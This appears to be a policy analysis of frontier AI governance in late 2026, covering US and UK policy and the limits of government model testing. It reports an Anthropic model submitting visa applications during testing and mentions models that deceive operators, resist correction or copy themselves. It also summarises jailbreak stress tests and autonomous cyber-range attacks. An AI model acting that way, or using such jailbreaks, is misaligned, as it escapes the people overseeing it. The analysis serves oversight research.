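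Banks have a similar structure, in which one team manages the risks, a second checks the first, and auditors report to the board. This structure can catch honest mistakes and makes it harder for directors to claim they weren't told. But TechSpot points out that the AI companies can choose their own auditors and keep the findings to themselves, and the document contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

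Biden also obtained voluntary promises from leading developers in July 2023, including outside testing of models before release. His executive order added a reporting duty three months later, whereas Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president likewise praised working with the companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the country will stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

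### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

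The task force's first act concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force told companies to report any such rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not name a law that a company would break by acting too slowly. The European AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to report serious incidents, with fines for those that do not.

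The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the study will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last topic brings the risk that people lose control of AI systems into a federal assessment, but only for review and not yet for testing.

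Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Joint Commitment. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The September commitments had no deadlines until the companies met the task force at the beginning of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

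These steps are meaningful because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date. But the audit itself has no deadline, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had examined a model. Four weeks is also very little time to find an auditor, especially when six companies are looking at once.

### The case for concentrating on national security

The administration can argue that a government should start with dangers it can demonstrate. In a hacking test, a model either gets into the network or it doesn't, and shutting down a power grid is obviously harmful. Officials who tried to measure a model's effect on public debate would first have to agree on what a good effect was, and much of the country would distrust their answer. Lutnick's complaint about censorship reflects that distrust. A narrow mandate also suits a small staff and may be politically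 durable, since the testing programme survived under a president who set out to undo most of his predecessor's AI policy.

The argument from secret knowledge also applies well to hacking, because the NSA knows which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter and which methods work. Keeping the benchmark secret also helps keep its scores accurate, because published test questions tend to end up in companies' training data, and a model that has seen the answers gets a score that overstates its ability.

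The third part of the case is keeping the lead over China. The White House wants to get "the best and safest tech" to defenders quickly, and a long review would delay that while foreign developers caught up. The British institute estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A 30-day review uses up about 14% to 25% of that time, while a 90-day review would have used up about 43% to 75%. If attackers will soon be able to download similar abilities anyway, defenders gain more from getting the model early than from a very thorough review.

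I find nothing far-fetched in this as a case for testing cyber abilities first and quickly.

It is a weaker argument for testing little else, or for leaving the choice to developers. The NSA's knowledge would be as useful in a compulsory test, and a 30-day limit would protect the American lead just as well if Congress wrote it into law.

Testing also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems will hold sensitive details of many companies' models, along with data on cyber threats, which makes those systems an attractive target. An intruder could learn about several developers at once. The order requires protection against this but provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell how agencies would pay for parts of the order.

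### Risks outside the scope

CAISI tests models for biological and chemical weapons risks under its own agreements, but these risks play no part in deciding which models are covered by the executive order. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would stay below the order's threshold. The order would then offer no 30-day review and no early warning to partners, which in this case might be vaccine makers and public health laboratories.

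Loss of control is less clearly covered. Biden's order required companies to report any tests of self-replication. CAISSI's mandate names only cyber, biological and chemical risks, though it introduces them with "such as", which leaves room for others. The centre's practices for handling incidents address part of the problem. The Joint Commitment goes further by including alignment, but it leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they hire. Neither the order nor the centre's mandate expressly assigns a federal body to test whether a model deceives its operators or resists correction.

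The centre's work has less to do with biased decisions, invasions of privacy, large-scale manipulation and the loss of jobs. Biden's order had sections on civil rights, consumers and workers. Other agencies can still enforce ordinary law in these fields, where the harm depends largely on how an employer or a landlord uses a model. These are weaker reasons for leaving out manipulation, because testers can measure how persuasive a model is, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to assess the risk.

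De Mooy notes that better tests of individual models would still miss the risks of combining them. Companies increasingly combine several models into systems of agents that share information, use tools and give one another tasks. Two models, each below the threshold, might together carry out an attack that neither could alone. She wants reviewers to examine the whole system, including the data and tools it can reach, and to hold whoever assembled it responsible.

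The order also barely covers models that companies keep for themselves. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model still under development, but the period of government access runs up to a planned release to partners, so it never begins if the company plans no release.

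## The case for compulsory assessment in Britain and the United States

In both Britain and the United States, a developer can refuse to let officials test its model, and testers who find a serious danger can't stop the release. Supporters of compulsory assessment want to change both by law. The blogger oliritchie lists possible remedies for a dangerous model, including better safeguards, limits on who can use it, and stopping a company from building it. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation can recommend any of these, but few developers would agree to stop building a model on a recommendation alone.

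Labour accepted much of this case before it took office. Peter Kyle, later the science secretary, said the party would write the voluntary codes into law and make frontier companies release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. In January 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that voluntary approaches were failing and called for "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

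### The ten gaps in British law

*Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published on 18 November 2026, makes the fullest parliamentary case for compulsory assessment. It comes from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, on which the governing party has a majority. The committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members put this evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day, and then questioned AISI and senior officials. The report, the first of a series, was ready for printing four weeks later, which is quick for a select committee.

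The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Five concern what the state can find out. AISI has no statutory right of access to models. No independent body has to verify developers' safety claims, and developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release or report incidents. Whistleblowers have too little protection. Three more gaps concern control. The state has too little say over how companies train, contain and use models internally, it can't restrict or halt deployment, and there are too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models. The last two gaps are that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and that people who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.

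A statutory right of access would have helped in September 2026, when American developers withheld new models from British testers for 17 days, but it might not have solved the problem. The companies would have had to choose between British law and the wishes of the White House. Parliament would also have to decide what the right covered. If it covered only models about to go on sale, testers would still have no right to see the models that companies keep for their own research, which the committee treats as a separate gap.

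Independent verification means that somebody with no stake in a model's launch checks the developer's claims about the model. The checker also needs some freedom to publish. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript he published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. There may have been good security reasons for the redactions, but readers couldn't judge those reasons.

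Requiring evidence before release would be a bigger change, because it would move the burden of proof to the developer. At present, testers have to find a danger and persuade the developer that it matters. Under the requirement, the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, and failing to find a danger would not be enough. The difference is greatest when tests are inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4. Had there been a legal duty, somebody other than Anthropic would have decided whether the company's stricter safeguards were adequate.

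MPs had been asking about incidents for some time. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to the Hugging Face break-in and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. But it applies to essential services and the data centres and IT companies that support them. A hospital would have to report a break-in by an AI agent, while the developer that lost control of the agent might have no duty to tell anyone in Britain. The hospital might not know that the attacker was an AI agent, or whose agent it was.

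The power to stop a release is the most contentious of the ten. A regulator can't fairly block a model as too dangerous until someone has set a limit on acceptable danger, which is the first gap the committee identified. Britain has set such limits for other risks. The Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate such figures for a chemical plant from records of how often valves and pumps fail, but there are no comparable records for frontier models. AI thresholds would probably have to be based on what a model can do. For example, a model that can take over a defended cyber range without help might need specified safeguards before anyone outside the company could use it. Such a rule is workable, but choosing the ability and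 the safeguards is a political judgement as well as a technical one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for that decision.

The committee doesn't think powers over developers alone would be enough. It suggests that five approaches may be necessary: targeted laws on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A general duty to prevent harm would resemble Britain's workplace safety law of 1974, which requires employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable and doesn't list every hazard. That would suit a technology whose hazards change every few months, although companies might have to wait years for the courts to settle what the duty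 required.

### The call for an AI bill and a new regulator

Two months earlier, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It found that many bodies deal with some of AI's harms but none coordinates the others, so people can be harmed and have no means of redress. Rijo counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for both developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, and a ban on software that infers people's emotions. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

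The two committees might produce different laws. The human rights committee starts with people who lose a job, a benefit or their privacy because of an AI system, and much of its bill would govern ordinary uses of AI. The business committee concentrates on frontier models. One regulator could cover both areas, but checking whether a benefits office discriminates takes different skills from checking whether a model can escape from a test environment.

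Supporters of compulsory assessment also disagree about whether AISI should become the regulator. PoliticsHome's article proposes giving AISI regulatory powers, which would keep scarce experts in one place. If the regulator were separate, developers could keep talking to AISI in confidence without fearing that it would fine them. British aviation works roughly like this. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel people to hand over evidence but does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. The equivalent for AI would be an institute with a legal right to examine models and a regulator that acted on its findings. That seems the better arrangement, provided the regulator has enough specialists of its own to understand AISI's findings and disagree with them.

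### Why the government has not legislated

Ministers have given several reasons for waiting. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs in May 2026 that many existing regulations already apply to AI at the point of use, and cited new powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. That is a fair answer about chatbots, but a law on how people use a model does not let anyone examine it before release.

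Narayan argued at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". When Breese (2026) put this to lawyers for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, John Buyers of the law firm CMS replied that the minister had overstated his case, since training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to civil claims by copyright holders but is unlikely to be a crime. Even if Narayan were right, the main danger would remain, because British hospitals and banks are exposed to models that companies train in California or Hangzhou.

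The conference followed a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government called a ban the wrong approach. Ministers can reject a ban and still require tests, so their answer doesn't settle the question of compulsory assessment.

The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators in its reply.

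### The Manchester Compact

Burnham gave the fullest answer to the MPs on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee. He proposed four principles, which the government calls guardrails, as a basis for international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
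4. AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis. When asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. He gave no timetable for a bill and accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not fully deal with the problem.

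Byrne told him that the principles echoed many of those in HC 689. They cover transparency, incident reporting and independent checks, and Burnham elaborated on the last, suggesting that the experts might work inside the companies. But none of the four principles expressly gives a public body the right to see a model or the power to stop its release.

There is a good argument for putting international agreement first. The business committee itself notes that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Common rules would bind them wherever they sold their models, and no country would lose business by being strict. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading companies had said intervention was needed, so he may find the companies more willing to accept it than they were a year ago.

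The difficulty is time. Britain takes over the G20 presidency at a meeting in Miami, but Burnham is aiming for agreement only at the summit in November 2027. At the five-month doubling time that Narayan reported to Parliament, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete would grow in the 12 months before that summit by a factor of

2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

Business Quarter reports that Burnham acknowledged governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before then. American support is also uncertain. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he called for "a single set of global principles and standards" at the UN in September, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding, so Parliament would still have to write the British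 rules even if a compact succeeded.

National law can also precede an international agreement and make it easier to reach. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nine years before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. By then, American manufacturers had had to find alternatives. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was a leading producer of CFCs, while Britain is mainly a buyer of frontier AI. Still, a government that asks others to accept independent checks would be more persuasive if its own law required them.

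### Federal bills in the United States

Congress is debating how much authority to give federal testers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give them the most information. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, and it has not become law. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which has experience of classified work because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. A company that did not comply could not deploy its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

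The bill is mainly a way to gather evidence, with a strong penalty for companies that refuse to provide it. A company that gave the department everything it asked for could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The bill leaves the harder decision about permanent federal oversight for later, and the department would have a year to send Congress a plan.

The House Science Committee has considered a much milder law. Its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would give the testing centre in NIST a statutory basis as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Developers could voluntarily agree with the centre on classified or unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security. Within 180 days, the director would publish a definition of the systems covered, and could choose whether to publish evaluations. The text expressly gives the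 director no regulatory or enforcement powers, so nobody could use it to block a model.

It would still make the centre more secure, because a president could no longer abolish it or rewrite its purpose by order, as Lutnick and Trump did between them in 2025 and 2026. The section would expire after five years, however. It authorises $20 million a year, which is a third more than IFP's figure for the centre's current budget but less than a quarter of what IFP thinks it needs. It would also let the centre pay up to 15 specialists well above normal government rates.

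Its confidentiality clause is more troubling for people who want assessment to have consequences. The centre could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This would encourage companies to be frank. But if a developer told federal testers about a serious weakness, the clause could also prevent a state regulator from acting on that disclosure.

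Anthropic has proposed something between the two. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main frontier bill before Congress. But the draft includes a power to stop a release, which the House committee's text lacks.

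Suppose federal testers find, ten days before a launch, that a model can break into the control systems of power stations and that its safeguards are easy to defeat. Under the House text, they could warn the company and perhaps publish their evaluation. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company would have had to submit to the test but could still launch the model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could go to court. The company might argue that the risk was not imminent because nobody was known to be planning an attack, and a judge would have ten days to decide a question on which experts disagree. Requiring a court's approval protects companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but requiring the risk to be imminent could keep the government from stopping a dangerous model before its release, which is when it needs to be stopped.

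### What California and New York require

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

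Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. They must also regularly send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which Executive Order 14409 largely misses. The law also protects whistleblowers.

Under California's SB 53, the developer does the assessing and doesn't have to hire an outside evaluator. The state can't block a release. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties and 0.0025% for a company with revenue of $40 billion. The publicity would probably hurt a large developer more than the fine. SB 53 also makes it a breach of the law for a company to break its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise it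 to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety protocols, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated the removal of that prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

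### Whether federal law should override the states

The American dispute over compulsory assessment is partly about whether the states or the federal government may require it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for a national law that would override them. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so overriding one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

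Supporters of overriding state laws argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and that a model released in one state is available in all of them. They add that states have no access to intelligence on foreign hackers or weapons programmes. These are good reasons to prefer a federal law on frontier models to a collection of state laws, but not to abolish the state laws before a federal one exists, because SB 53 contains some of the few binding duties that American developers now have.

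The breadth of an override matters as much as its timing. Anthropic's draft would displace some state laws, and the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and would change. A narrow clause could replace state rules only where federal law required the same reports and tests, and keep state laws on fraud, children or discrimination. SB 53 already allows for this in incident reporting, where California's emergency office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. But if Congress overrode the states with something like the House committee's text, it would remove the states' weak duties without replacing them.

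### Objections to compulsion

Some opponents accept the need for rules but not for a new body to enforce them. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, told peers in June 2026 that he did not support a single AI regulator, and that existing regulators should instead apply common principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His approach works where the harm depends on how the AI is used. A medical regulator, for example, is better placed than an AI regulator to judge a diagnostic tool. But no single regulator of hospitals, banks or water companies is responsible for a model that can attack all three, and none of them can inspect it while it is still in the developer's data centre.

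Another objection is that legislators will choose the wrong tests and be unable to correct them in time. The 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could go out of date, just as the European one has. Parliament and Congress can reduce this danger by putting the duties and powers in the statute and letting a regulator update the thresholds and methods. This approach leaves companies less certain about what the law will require next year and gives the regulator wide discretion, which legislators need to supervise.

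Civil libertarians and open-source developers have more reason to worry about a power to stop releases. Officials could use it against a company that had annoyed the government, or to favour a better-connected competitor. The export control order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that an administration can already do something similar with powers meant for other purposes. A dedicated law could require published criteria, written reasons, a time limit and a quick appeal. These safeguards would give companies more protection than they have now, as long as the law also stopped officials from using the older powers to get round it.

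The hardest objection to answer in Britain is that developers might launch there late or not at all, because it has about 69 million people against the EU's 450 million. AISI would lose the cooperation it has, and British businesses would lose tools that their competitors were using to find software flaws. Supporters can answer that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, that OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, and that developers have accepted harsher penalties in the EU without leaving. Britain could also reduce the burden by accepting model reports that developers had already written for the AI Office. But no British law can keep out an open-weight model published abroad, so the state would still have to rely on testing such models quickly and warning the people at risk.

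## Whether government tests can measure the risks

A power to demand a model or block its release is only useful if testers can tell whether the model is dangerous. Government testers have four main methods. They set models questions and tasks, measure how much models help people with laboratory work, try to break safeguards, and have models attack simulated networks. These methods are good at showing that a model can do something and that newer models do it better, but much worse at showing that a model can't do something, or how much harm will follow if it can.

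### Questions and tasks

The cheapest method is an exam. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. Specialists with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022 models did worse than the biologists, but by 2025 the best did about 60% better. That sounds close to mastery, but the experts' own score was low, so the best models still got only about 61% of the marks:

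0.38 × 1.6 ≈ 0.61

The institute normally gave each model ten tries at each task. Language models do some of the marking, which makes this much repetition practical but adds a source of error. The institute says checking its automatic markers remains a significant part of its work on methods.

Agent tasks test whether a model can use its knowledge over many steps without help. The institute grades the tasks by how long a human expert would take or how much experience a person would need. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Their success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% to 50% over roughly the same period. In 2025 a model completed for the first time an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience.

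A model's average score over many tasks can hide its failure at an essential one. On 11 tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The models did well at early stages such as obtaining computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. A model that passes 60% of such tests may be no closer to replicating itself than one that passes 40% if both always fail at the same necessary step.

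American work of this kind includes an evaluation platform at NIST and DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry with both civilian and military uses.

### Uplift studies in biology and chemistry

An exam can't show whether someone without training could act on a model's answers, so the institute also ran uplift studies. In one, people with no scientific background tried to write step-by-step laboratory instructions, called a protocol, for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

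Odds are successes divided by failures, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. Suppose 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol. Their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the other group's odds and success rate would be:

0.25 × 4.7 ≈ 1.18
1.18 ÷ 2.18 ≈ 54%

If only 2% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean that just under 9% of the other group succeeded. An official would probably react differently to these two results even though the odds ratio is the same, so a published odds ratio should come with the success rates.

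Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. The AI Security Institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. It checked some protocols in a laboratory and found that they could work. In other internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or the most diligent participants may have both used it more and worked more carefully. Somebody trying to make a weapon would also have to obtain materials and avoid the police, which laboratory studies don't test.

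### Stress tests of safeguards

In a stress test, testers pose as attackers and try to get a model to give help its developer has forbidden. By the end of 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Since every system failed, the institute compared them by how long an expert took to break them. One model withstood requests about biological misuse for ten minutes. Another, released six months later, withstood them for more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. That is progress, but the time depends on what attackers already know. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required the testers to find a new one. If they had published it, other attackers might have been able to break the model in minutes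 until the developer fixed the weakness.

The results also varied by subject. Companies had put most effort into preventing biological misuse, and testers often found it much easier to get prohibited help with other subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. A government therefore can't assume that a developer with good biological safeguards also has good cyber safeguards, or that its next model will have better ones.

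Developers also publish their own figures. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate is a less demanding measure than the institute's, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request and needs only one version to work.

### The cyber range result of December 2026

A cyber range is closer to a real attack than separate hacking puzzles are, because the model has to find its own way through a whole network and recover from its mistakes. The Trends Report found that models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages of one nine-stage range, but seldom the other two. Models then improved quickly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company, in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6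 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten.

The Last Ones was weakly defended, and its designers had planted a way in. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the NCSC helped review its design. The network has three separately managed parts, for corporate work, administration and research. The model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and testers told it only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research part.

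OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Beyond applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

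Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this network. If the true success rate were below about 78%, 12 straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user of the public versions would not get the same performance. The network was also unusual in having no cloud services and no real users, which removed some ways in but left the model less to search. The testers had turned off one Windows protection for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its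 Own?* (2026), the next version of the range will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

The most important omission is a security team. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody, human or AI, watched for intruders and responded. A rough calculation shows how much difference that could make. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, like the one in The Last Ones, and a security team has a 5% chance of noticing each step and throwing the intruder out. The chance of finishing would be:

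0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

A team that misses 19 out of 20 steps would still stop about four attacks in five. Real steps aren't independent, and teams sometimes ignore alerts they see, but an attacker who always succeeds against an unwatched network could fail most of the time against a watched one. That is less reassuring when each attempt costs only $168, because an attacker with a 19% success rate would spend less than $900 per successful break-in and could try a different company each time. Small organisations often have nobody watching their networks, so the range may be fairly realistic for them.

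*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, contains some evidence on how well the model avoids detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Its score for evading detection barely changed, at 52% compared with 51% for the older model.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The two findings are compatible if the evaluators mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many good practices but lacked some protections that a careful bank would have. A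 legal threshold based on this ability would have to specify which protections make a target hardened.

On the day the results came out, while that question was still open, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This seems a reasonable use of the result, since the advice to improve defences would be sound even if the real success rate were much lower.

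### What it means when a model fails

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. Even under the same conditions, a model can fail by chance.

Suppose testers give a model 30 attempts at a task and it fails them all. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. Statisticians usually rule out only those values of p that would make the result less than 5% likely, so the highest value they can't rule out is given by:

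(1 − p)^30 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The model may therefore succeed nearly 10% of the time, although the testers have never seen it succeed. Somebody who made ten attempts with such a model would succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 0.095)^10 ≈ 0.63

A model that fails all ten tries, the usual number in the Trends Report, could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 300 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, which a government can afford for its most important tests but not for every task. In 2026 the institute released optstop, a tool that keeps a test running only where the estimate is not yet good enough.

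Attackers can also repeat their attempts, and weaker models make that cheap. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, one run of a lengthy range test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. A model that rarely succeeds may still be dangerous if each failed attempt costs about a dollar and goes unnoticed.

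Repeating a test only reduces errors due to chance. If the set-up keeps a model from showing its full abilities, testers can run the test 300 times and still underestimate what it can do.

### What weakens the inference from test to risk

Tests most often hold a model back through poor elicitation, which means failing to draw out its full ability. A model needs scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. AISI's testers spent two weeks improving one model's scaffolding, which raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed only about 13% as much computing as the original to reach a 25% success rate. The contractor Booz Allen ran into a similar problem when it ranked 18 models by their ability to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but cheap added software then closed the gap, according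 to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). The ranking had measured the models together with their tools, which an attacker can change in an afternoon.

Test results also depend on how much computation an agent may use on a task, which testers normally limit. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising these limits changes how capable models appear, which tasks they can solve and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. A government that compares this year's score with last year's under the same limit may therefore get the trend wrong, especially if newer models make better use of extra computation.

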